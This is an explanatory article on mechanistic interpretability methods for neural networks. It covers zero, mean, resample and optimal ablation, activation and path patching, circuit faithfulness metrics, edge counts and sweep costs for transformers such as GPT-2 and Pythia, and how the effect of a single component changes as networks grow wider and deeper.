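# Intervening on individual components of neural networks as they grow wider and deeper

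## What it means to intervene on one part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which takes in numbers, combines them and passes on the result. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, but the people who train a network do not choose what each unit does, and usually do not know. One way to find out is to change a single unit in the trained network, run it again and compare the outputs. Researchers call this an intervention. Some intervene to learn how a network produces a behaviour, which is the aim of the field of mechanistic interpretability. Others want to change the behaviour, for example to make a classifier's decisions depend less on a person's race or gender.

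Both aims get harder as networks grow, because there are more parts to test, each test takes more computation, and most parts matter less on their own. Two questions therefore recur: how much computation does it take to find the parts that matter, and what happens when someone removes them?

### Networks as graphs

A feedforward network consists of neurons arranged in layers, and numbers pass only from earlier layers to later ones. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and usually a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

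In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) treat a neural network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the weights between them as edges. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

This example uses a network of three neurons with invented weights. Neuron A receives the input x and passes it on if it is positive. Neurons B and C form the next layer. B doubles A's activation, and C adds 1 to it. The output is B + C. When x is 3, A is 3, B is 6, C is 4 and the output is 10. The network has a depth of two, and its layers have widths of one and two. A sends the same activation along both of its edges, which have weights of 2 and 1.

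Today's language models are mostly transformers, whose graph looks different. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token. The length of that vector is the hidden dimension. The vector changes as it passes through a stack of blocks, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head takes information from the current and earlier tokens and adds its result to the current token's vector. Then an MLP block (a small feedforward network, short for multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately and adds its own result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a block with two additions. In simplified notation, and leaving out a normalisation step, they are:

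h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the block, and Attn(h) is the sum of the heads' outputs. After the last block, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token.

Because each component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks so far. A head in block 10 therefore receives the output of a head in block 2 directly, and the graph needs an edge between them despite the seven blocks in between. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call these links "virtual weights" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and calculate them by multiplying the matrix that puts one component's output into the stream by the matrix through which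 the later component takes its input. So an edge in a transformer, unlike one in the three-neuron network, has no stored weight of its own to delete.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) points out that a node can be a whole attention head or MLP block, a single neuron, or a component at one token position. A node can also be a learned feature, which is a pattern across many neurons, often a direction in activation space, that corresponds to one concept. Researchers turned to features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

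Width also needs defining in a transformer, since it can mean the hidden dimension, the number of heads or the size of the MLP layers. A model can be larger by one measure and smaller by another, as with two models from the open Pythia family used in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Pythia-410m has 24 layers, a hidden dimension of 1,024 and 16 heads per layer. Pythia-1b has a hidden dimension of 2,048, but only 16 layers and 8 heads per layer.

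### Ablation, and measuring its effect

The effect of an intervention is the value of some output measure after the intervention minus its value before. For language models, the measure is often the difference between two logits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They looked at how it completes sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after words like "John gave a drink to". Their measure was the logit of the right name (Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (John), which averaged 3.56. If changing one head lowered that average to 3.00, the effect would be −0.56. Effects can also be positive. Wang and colleagues found two heads that made the right name less likely, so disrupting their direct contribution to the output raised the difference.

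Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally trust logit differences more than probabilities as measures of an intervention's effect, because components add to logits roughly linearly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

An ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that should not carry the information of interest. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on some other input (resample ablation). In the three-neuron network with x = 3, suppose that A's average activation is 2 and that the other input happens to be 5:

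| Replacement for A's activation | A | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | −9 |
| Mean | 2 | 7 | −3 |
| Resample | 5 | 16 | +6 |

The neuron is the same in every row, but its measured effect changes in size and even in sign. In practice, researchers average over many inputs, which reduces the noise from any single resample, but the result still depends on the choice of replacement.

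Setting a component's activation to zero is the simplest option but the hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later nodes may depend on the component's average activation as if it were a bias. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the inputs and removes what varies, so the choice of inputs determines what gets removed. In all of their test sentences, one name appears twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the model uses to find the answer, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

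Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement can hurt performance by deleting information that later components use, and that it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage on average. On the task with the two names, for the median head or MLP block, this constant caused 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of the damage from mean ablation and 18% of the damage from resampling. If they are right, most of the damage measured by the usual ablations comes from the inserted value, so a large effect is weaker evidence that a component is important than it appears.

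### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement activation from an input the researcher has chosen for a specific contrast. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this "resample ablation", but Li and Janson use that term only when the input is random.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the method with two prompts. The model should complete the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome" and the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", with "Paris". Both are short English statements of a landmark's location, so patching between them picks out components that handle the landmark itself. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out components that handle language.

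A single patch takes three runs. The numbers here are invented, and the measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. The difference is +4.0.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The difference is −3.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one MLP block, say in layer 8 at the landmark's token, with the output saved from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes as usual. The difference is now +1.2.

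The effect of the patch is 1.2 − (−3.0) = 4.2, the gap between the patched and corrupted runs, which is how *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) defines the patching effect. To compare prompts, researchers often divide this effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. That gap is 7.0 here, so the patch restores 60% of it. The fraction becomes unstable when the gap is small, so the experiments in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how language models count letters, include only prompt pairs whose gap exceeds 0.5.

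The same patch can run in the other direction, from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. Suppose this lowers the difference from 4.0 to 2.6, an effect of −1.4, or 20% of the gap. The two results do not conflict, because restoring a clean activation (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted one (noising) tests whether the clean one is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both of two components (AND), corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough (OR), restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works.

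Real models contain something close to the case where either component is enough. Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. A small effect can therefore mean that a component is redundant rather than unused.

Many tests can reuse the same two unpatched runs, but each component needs its own patched run. Attribution patching avoids these separate runs by using gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once.

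### Nodes, edges and weights

Intervening on a node changes the signal to every node it feeds, while intervening on an edge changes the signal to only one. In the three-neuron network with x = 3, setting A to zero had an effect of −9. Setting only the signal from A to B to zero leaves C at 4, so the output is 4 and the effect is −6. Setting only the signal from A to C to zero gives an output of 7 and an effect of −3. The two edge effects add up to the node effect because nothing later in this network combines B and C non-linearly, but in deeper networks edge effects generally don't add up this way.

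Researchers can patch a single edge in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum. They give one receiving component a version of the stream in which the sender's output comes from the corrupted run, while every other component receives the clean version. Patching one edge at a time distinguishes a head that contributes to the logits directly from one that only supplies information to a later head that does. In node patching, which replaces the head's output everywhere, the model's output can change in either case.

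*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) goes further and intervenes on whole paths from input to output. Its example is a two-layer network in which each layer adds its output to its input, as in a transformer. This network has four paths, since a signal can pass through or skip each layer, and every extra layer doubles the number. Testing every path soon becomes impractical, and most automated methods, including Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm, go no further than edges.

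All of these interventions change activations for one run and leave the stored weights the same. Pruning changes the weights. Setting the weight from A to B to zero has the same result as zero-ablating that edge, but on every future input. Soft pruning shrinks weights gradually. If the weight from A to B falls from 2 to 1, the output drops from 10 to 7 for x = 3 and from 16 to 11 for x = 5.

Venkatesh and colleagues use the word "interventions" only for edits to weights. They pruned networks trained on biased data and tested whether they could choose where to prune using information flow, a measure of how much a node's activation reveals about a chosen variable. Much of the work on language models instead uses temporary patches, because it aims to explain behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

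### Circuits and faithfulness

Testing components one at a time doesn't show whether the important ones can together produce a behaviour without the rest of the network. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that reproduces a chosen behaviour when researchers ablate everything else, and its faithfulness is how closely it does so. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small contains 26 attention heads. When the other heads were ablated, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

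Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a formula that also accounts for what remains when every component is ablated:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the output measure, and "empty" is the model with all components ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model on this measure. The formula gives the same 87% for the GPT-2 circuit if the empty model has no preference between the names.

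A faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network, and Miller and colleagues found that small changes in method could alter the score substantially. For example, researchers can keep only the edges in the circuit or every outgoing edge of its nodes. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models and found that keeping all the outgoing edges inflated the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also reports that one standard faithfulness test gave the higher score to the worse of two circuits in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

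## Counting the nodes and edges, and the cost of testing each one

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Testing every component directly, called a sweep, takes one forward pass per component for each prompt. The compute needed for each prompt is therefore the number of components multiplied by the compute for one forward pass.

### Dense networks

In a dense network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. A network with L hidden layers of n neurons each has L × n nodes. Each pair of neighbouring hidden layers has n² edges between them, so there are (L − 1) × n² edges, plus those at the input and output. The number of nodes therefore grows in proportion to depth times width, and the number of edges grows roughly in proportion to depth times the square of width.

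Three hidden layers of 100 neurons have 300 nodes and 20,000 edges between them. Doubling the width gives 600 nodes and 80,000 edges. Doubling the depth instead also gives 600 nodes, but only 50,000 edges.

A forward pass takes about one multiplication per edge, so each test also takes longer in a larger network. Testing all 20,000 edges on one input takes 20,000 forward passes of about 20,000 multiplications each, or about 400 million in all. If the three layers were ten times as wide, with 1,000 neurons each, there would be 2 million edges, and testing them all would take about 4 trillion multiplications, 10,000 times as many.

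### Edges in a transformer

A transformer has few nodes per layer if each attention head and MLP block counts as one. But the residual stream gives each component edges to every later layer, not just the next one.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts the edges in a transformer with two layers, each containing one attention block and one MLP block. The first attention block has one incoming edge, from the token embedding, which is the vector that starts the stream. The first MLP block has two, from the embedding and the first attention block's output. The second attention block has three, the second MLP block has four and the final output has five, for a total of 15.

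The same reasoning gives a formula for any number of layers L and heads per layer H. Each layer has H + 1 components, the heads and the MLP block. Suppose first that they all take the same input, as in the Pythia models, where each block computes attention and the MLP in parallel. No component then has an edge to another in its own layer. Suppose also that each head counts as a single destination. The edges fall into these groups:

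- 1 edge from the embedding straight to the output
- L(H + 1) edges from the embedding to the components
- L(H + 1) edges from the components to the output
- (H + 1)² edges between each pair of layers, of which there are L(L − 1)/2

Adding them up gives:

E = 1 + 2L(H + 1) + (H + 1)² L(L − 1)/2

For Pythia-70m, which has 6 layers of 8 heads, this is 1 + 108 + 1,215 = 1,324. The formula reproduces the counts that Bayat Makou and colleagues report for all five of their models:

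| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Hidden dimension | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 512 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 12 | 768 | 11,467 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 80,581 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 10,009 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 80,581 |

Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m but only an eighth as many edges. Most of its extra parameters come from its larger hidden dimension, which does not enter the formula because an edge counts once regardless of the length of the vector it carries. For the same reason, Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have identical counts. Percentages of edges are therefore hard to compare between models. For example, a circuit that keeps 9.4% of Pythia-1b's edges has fewer edges than one that keeps 4.3% of Pythia-410m's.

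Counts for the GPT-2 models usually follow a finer convention. GPT-2's MLP block comes after the heads of its own layer, so each head has an additional edge to that block. A head also uses its input in three ways, to compute queries, keys and values. Queries and keys together determine which tokens the head attends to, and values carry the information it copies from them. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) treats these three inputs as separate destinations, so a layer has 3H + 1 destinations but still only H + 1 sources.

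The derivation starts with the edges from earlier layers. The first layer has one source before it, the embedding, and each further layer has H + 1 more. Adding up the sources available to each of the L layers gives L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2, and each source connects to all 3H + 1 destinations in the layer. The heads add LH edges to the MLP blocks of their own layers. Finally, the output receives L(H + 1) + 1 edges, one from each component and one from the embedding. The total is:

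E = (3H + 1)[L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2] + LH + L(H + 1) + 1

For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, the formula gives 32,491 edges, the same number that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. For GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads, it gives 2,235,025, which matches the count that Bian and colleagues report. For CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 40 layers of 40 heads, it gives 3,877,661, while *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,872,820. The difference of 4,841 is exactly the number of edges that leave the embedding.

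GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m have the same numbers of layers and heads, but the published edge count for GPT-2 small is almost three times as high because the two counts use different conventions. Of the 21,024 additional edges, 20,880 come from counting queries, keys and values separately, and 144 come from the order of attention and MLP. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), which deals with speech models, uses another convention and counts 3H + 2 direct edges for the first block, where the second formula gives 4H + 1. It also finds that the number of indirect edges grows quadratically as later blocks are traced back to the input.

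### The cost of a full edge sweep

The other factor is the cost of each forward pass. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, estimate the number of arithmetic operations in one transformer block. For a prompt of n tokens, a hidden dimension of d and an MLP block with f × d neurons, it is about:

n d²(8 + 4f) + 4n²d

With the common choice of f = 4, this becomes 24nd² + 4n²d. The second term is the compute used to compare tokens and combine their values, and it is small for short prompts. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 small, where d is 768, it is less than 1% of the total. For a fixed short prompt, the compute for a forward pass through L blocks is therefore roughly proportional to L × d².

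Both edge formulas grow roughly as L² × H² in large models. If designers keep the size of each head fixed as they widen a model, H grows in proportion to d, and the number of edges grows as L² × d². Multiplying this by the cost of a forward pass gives the cost of a full sweep:

L²d² × Ld² = L³d⁴

Doubling the hidden dimension, along with the number of heads, multiplies the compute needed for a sweep by 16, while doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 8. But doubling the hidden dimension also roughly quadruples the number of parameters, while doubling the depth only doubles it. For the same fourfold increase in parameters, widening the model multiplies the compute for a sweep by 16 and deepening it multiplies the compute by 64.

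This table applies the reported edge counts and the L × d² estimate to larger models, with GPT-2 small as the baseline:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of one forward pass | Number of edges | Cost of a full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 17 | 69 | about 1,200 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 5,120 | 148 | 119 | about 17,700 |

GPT-2 XL has the same head size as GPT-2 small, and the L³d⁴ rule predicts the compute for its sweep almost exactly. CodeLlama-13B has heads twice as large, so it has half as many as the rule assumes, and its sweep takes only about a quarter of the predicted compute. The Pythia models depart from the rule even further. Pythia-1.4b has twice the hidden dimension of Pythia-410m but the same number of heads, so its sweep takes 4 times as much compute, rather than the 16 times the rule predicts. A sweep of Pythia-1b takes only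 about a third as much compute as one of Pythia-410m, although each forward pass takes more.

Bhaskar and colleagues timed ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm for testing edges one by one and removing those with little effect. On GPT-2 small with 200 examples, it took 18,783 seconds, or a little over five hours, on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Multiplying this by 17,700 gives about ten years for CodeLlama-13B. The extrapolation is rough because large models often use a GPU more efficiently than small ones, but it explains why researchers turned to gradient methods, which score every edge in a few passes.

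Researchers can reduce the computation a sweep needs without estimating anything. Nothing before the patched component changes, so they can save those activations and recompute only the later layers. This reduces the computation by a constant factor but doesn't change how it grows. They can also patch each source once and record how much all the later nodes change. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) uses this approach on networks with adapters (small trainable modules added to an existing model), so the number of runs grows with the number of source nodes rather than the number of edges. However, this test measures something different, because a later node may change due to signals that passed through other components, and that change may not affect the network's output.

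Testing edges one at a time also misses redundant edges, whose effect appears only when researchers remove them together. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so testing every pair would take about 16,000 times as much computation as testing each edge alone.

### Neurons and token positions

Dividing the same network more finely increases the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but those MLP blocks contain 36,864 neurons. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains 55,465 additional parameters to decide which nodes of GPT-2 small to keep, more than the number of edges between its heads and MLP blocks. Each of the 3,072 neurons in one MLP block can influence each of the 3,072 in any later block, which makes about 623 million candidate edges between neurons, five times the number of parameters in the model.

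To find out at which token a component matters, researchers can treat each neuron at each token position as a separate node. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 80 layers and 32,768 neurons in each MLP block, or about 2.6 million neurons in total. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, that makes 2.7 billion neuron nodes.

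Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If every patch required a full forward pass, sweeping the neurons on this one prompt would take about two-thirds as much computation as training the model.

For a prompt of n tokens and a model with L layers and hidden dimension d, the number of neuron nodes grows as n × L × d, since the MLP size is usually a fixed multiple of d. The compute for a forward pass grows as n × L × d² if the prompt is short relative to d. The compute for a neuron sweep grows as the product of the two, n²L²d³. Doubling the hidden dimension multiplies it by 8, and doubling either the depth or the prompt length multiplies it by 4.

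An edge that stays at one position also has a separate copy for each token, so GPT-2 small has up to 650,000 of them on a 20-token prompt. Attention moves information between positions, which adds more edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses query, key and value edges to connect a head at one position to the same head at that position and every earlier one. A 20-token prompt has 210 such pairs of positions, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small add 60,480 key and value edges alone, and this number grows with the square of the prompt length.

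Most automated methods avoid this growth by combining each edge's scores across positions, but that can hide important edges. If an edge raises the output measure at one token and lowers it at another, the two effects can cancel. Haklay and colleagues tested this with estimated edge scores for GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names. The top 1% of edges when opposite effects could cancel across positions differed by 17.1% from the top 1% when they could not, while sets from different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%. On another task, in which the model completes a range of years, keeping positions separate produced similarly faithful circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

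Separate positions are harder to use when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token may play different roles in different prompts. Haklay and colleagues group tokens by role. In sentences about when an event took place, "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, although one is longer. This makes prompts of different lengths comparable, and the final graph has one position per role rather than per token.

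### Prompt pairs, repeated runs and learned features

These counts are for a single pair of prompts. Researchers average effects over many pairs, and each additional pair requires another sweep. Kramár and colleagues built a small version of the two-name task with only 6 names, and it still had 120 prompt pairs. Testing Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron nodes on 120 pairs of 1,024-token prompts would take more than 320 billion patched runs.

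Processing prompts in batches makes better use of a GPU, but each added prompt still requires more computation. When Bhaskar and colleagues doubled the number of examples from 200 to 400, ACDC's running time on GPT-2 small rose from 5.2 to 11.3 hours. At that rate, ACDC would take about four months to run on the 100,000 examples they used to test two other methods.

Researchers also have to repeat the search to learn whether its result is stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from their five Pythia models, using five types of input and three separate samples of each. Each extraction used 1,050 training examples. The whole process took about 736 GPU-hours, and they say this limited how many repeats and settings they could try, even though their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

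Learned features increase the number of candidates most of all. Researchers usually obtain them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a dictionary, which is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. For GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues used 32,768 features at each layer to represent vectors of length 768, for a total of 393,216 features across the 12 layers. There are about 1.07 billion possible edges between the features of any two layers, and about 71 billion across all pairs of layers. Doubling the size of the dictionaries would quadruple both edge counts without any change to the model.

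Only a few features are active on any one token. A feature that is inactive on both prompts of a pair has no effect when patched, so a sweep of that pair can skip it. This helps less with larger datasets, such as the 8,551 sentences that Yin and colleagues used, because different prompts activate different features.

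## How the effect of one component changes with width and depth

As a network gains components, ablating any one of them should change the output less, because the others contribute a larger share of it. In trained networks, the effect of ablating a typical component shrinks at roughly the rate simple arithmetic predicts, but a few components can keep very large effects however big the network becomes.

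### A baseline for width

Suppose that n neurons send contributions c₁ to cₙ to an output, which is their average:

y = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Setting neuron i to zero changes the output by −cᵢ/n. If the contributions cᵢ are similar in size and mostly have the same sign, the output is about as large as one contribution, so the ablation removes about 1/n of the output.

Untrained networks usually follow a different rule. Designers draw the starting weights at random and make each one about 1/√n in size, so the output is:

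y = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / √n

Here the contributions are independent and as likely to be negative as positive. The variances of independent quantities add, so if each contribution has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by √n gives y a variance of σ² at any width. Removing one neuron changes y by cᵢ/√n, which is typically about 1/√n of y's standard deviation. This share is larger than 1/n because most of the contributions cancel out.

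| Neurons in the layer | Effect when similar contributions are averaged | Effect when independent contributions are summed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Both calculations assume that the contributions are of similar size, that the researcher picks a neuron without regard to how much it contributes, and that later layers do not react to its removal. Training can make any of these assumptions false.

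Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove a related result for trained networks. Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer that averages the contributions of N neurons, as in the first formula. After training, they remove all but M neurons and divide the remaining sum by M instead of N. The loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises, then changes by at most an amount proportional to:

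√(log M / M)

Another term becomes negligible if the training steps are small enough. The bound therefore depends mainly on how many neurons remain, and hardly at all on the original number. Keeping 10,000 neurons instead of 100 makes the bound about seven times smaller.

The proof works because the neurons of a very wide trained network behave almost like independent draws from a single distribution, so any M of them can be used to estimate the same average. For deeper networks, the proof also requires M to be much larger than the number of inputs and the first and last layers to stay fixed during training.

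For a single neuron, M is N − 1, and the bound shrinks as √(log N / N), which is slower than 1/N. The result also applies only if the choice of neurons to remove doesn't depend on training. Searching a trained network for its most important neuron breaks this condition, so the theorem doesn't bound that neuron's effect.

Shevchenko and Mondelli also removed half the neurons from each hidden layer of real image classifiers. With 12,800 neurons per layer, this raised the error rate of a two-layer network by only 0.35 percentage points on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small photographs, the increase was 3.6 points. In every case they tested, the increase shrank rapidly as the networks became wider.

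### What the extra units do

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of image classifier, and some small networks on artificial data, at between a quarter and four times the standard width. The wider networks were at least as accurate as the narrow ones. The researchers then counted two types of unnecessary unit in each network.

Units are prunable if removing them changes the output little. Casper and colleagues counted them by ablating random sets of units and recording how many they could remove before 20% of the network's predicted labels changed. Units are redundant if their activations are a weighted sum of the activations of other units in the same layer. The researchers calculated how many independent patterns of activation explained 95% of the variation in a layer, and counted any units beyond that number as redundant.

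The results are summarised as a gain, g, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. In an untrained network, the expected gain is 2. Each of n units contributes 1/n of the output's variance, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 1/√n of the output's, as in the second formula. Removing a given proportion of the units therefore does the same damage at any width, and a layer twice as wide has twice as many prunable units.

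In the trained networks, the gain was above 2 except for redundancy in Inception-v3, a large image classifier, and prunability in a network that had memorised random labels. Suppose, for example, that 40 of the 100 units in a layer are prunable and the gain is 2.3. Doubling the width gives 92 prunable units out of 200. The number of units that matter rises from 60 to 108, but their share of the layer falls from 60% to 54%.

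This measure concerns random groups of units, so it doesn't give the effect of each unit alone. A redundant unit can still have a large effect, as Casper and colleagues show by constructing a network in which two identical units nearly cancel each other out. For example, a unit with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2 can be replaced by two copies with outgoing weights of 51 and −49, and the output is still 2. Ablating the original unit would have changed the output to 0, but ablating the first copy changes it to −49. Each copy has a much larger effect than the original unit did, even though the pair contains no more information.

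When Casper and colleagues widened versions of the AlexNet image classifier, those with small starting weights gained mostly prunable units, while those with larger starting weights gained more redundant ones. Two networks of the same width and similar accuracy can therefore respond quite differently to ablation.

### Ablating units in pairs

Units within one layer can also differ greatly in their effects, and averaging over the layer would hide this. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST and ablated each of the 20 units in its first hidden layer in turn. Accuracy was 94.6% before ablation. Removing the most important unit lowered it by 44.5 percentage points, and removing one of the least important lowered it by 1.4. Four of the 20 units had similarly small effects, and their incoming weights had barely changed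 from their random starting values.

Meyes and colleagues then ablated pairs of units and found that some pairs did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In one case, the network still recognised more than half of the images of the digit 6 after either ablation alone, but misclassified those images after both. Either unit had been enough to identify them, so neither looked important for those images when tested separately.

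Joint effects can also exceed the sum of the individual effects when ablation improves performance. Ablating one unit improved recognition of the digit 5 by 3.14 points, and ablating another improved it by 0.45, but ablating both improved it by 5.16. A joint effect can also be smaller than the sum, as when a behaviour needs both components. If ablating any one of twenty components lowers performance by 0.1 points, ablating all twenty might lower it by 2 points, or by far more if they do the same job.

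### A baseline for depth

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the layers of a deep model resemble the neurons of a wide layer. Ignoring normalisation, the final stream is:

h_final = h₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + F_L

Here h₀ is the original token vector and F₁ to F_L are the outputs of the L layers. If those outputs are independent and similar in size, the variance of the stream grows in proportion to L and its length in proportion to √L. Removing one output then changes the final stream by about 1/√L of its length. If all the outputs point in the same direction, the stream's length grows in proportion to L and the change is about 1/L. In a model with 80 layers, the change is about 11% in the first case and 1.25% in the second.

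Some designs shrink each layer's output by a factor of L^(−α) to keep the stream from growing as models get deeper. *MuCon* (2026) gives the calculation. Each output now has a variance proportional to L^(−2α), and adding up L of them gives:

L × L^(−2α) = L^(1−2α)

This stays bounded only if α is at least ½. With α = ½, each layer contributes about 1/√L, and with α = 1, about 1/L.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for α = 1 in *Don't be lazy* and call the resulting training rules CompleteP. They show that with a smaller α, each layer's response to changes in its own weights becomes almost linear as the network gets deeper, so the layer makes less use of its non-linear functions. In the models they trained, which had between 2 and 128 layers, the best learning rate stayed the same at every depth only with α = 1. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports the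 same advantage for transformers similar to GPT-2. These rules control how much each layer can change the stream during training, but they don't determine the effect of ablating the layer afterwards.

The baseline also leaves out indirect effects. In an 80-layer network, removing layer 5 changes the input to 75 later layers, while removing layer 75 changes the input to only five. Early layers therefore have more ways to affect the output, even if every layer adds a vector of the same length.

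Normalisation makes this difference larger. Most language models rescale the stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP layer (Pre-LN). The layer receives an input of constant size, but it adds its output to the unscaled stream, which keeps growing. After 4 independent outputs of equal size, one more is half as long as the stream. After 64, it is an eighth as long, so it changes the stream's direction much less.

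### Measurements on language models

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in the Pythia models. The first and last layers turned it by large angles, close to 90 degrees in Pythia-410m, and these angles stayed large in deeper models. The middle layers turned it by much smaller angles, and their average fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers.

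Successive turns were only weakly related, so the middle layers did not seem to follow one smooth path. Liu and colleagues suggest that these layers instead make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel when the estimates are added. The layers would then closely resemble the averaged neurons in the first formula. In support, they fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 Chinchilla training runs and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth L fell as L to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. However, the deeper Pythia models are mostly wider as well, so the angles alone can't separate the effects of depth and width. A small turn may also still have a large effect on the output.

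Skipping a layer tests its effect directly. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run a maths problem through the model and save the residual stream at every layer.
2. Run it again, but pass the stream past one layer unchanged.
3. Compare what each later layer adds to the stream in the two runs.

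Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them and, except for a few layers near the very top, barely affected the processing of later tokens. But the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the current token, and they appear to adjust that prediction largely independently of each other. The size of a late layer's effect therefore depends on whether the researcher measures later computation or the model's immediate output.

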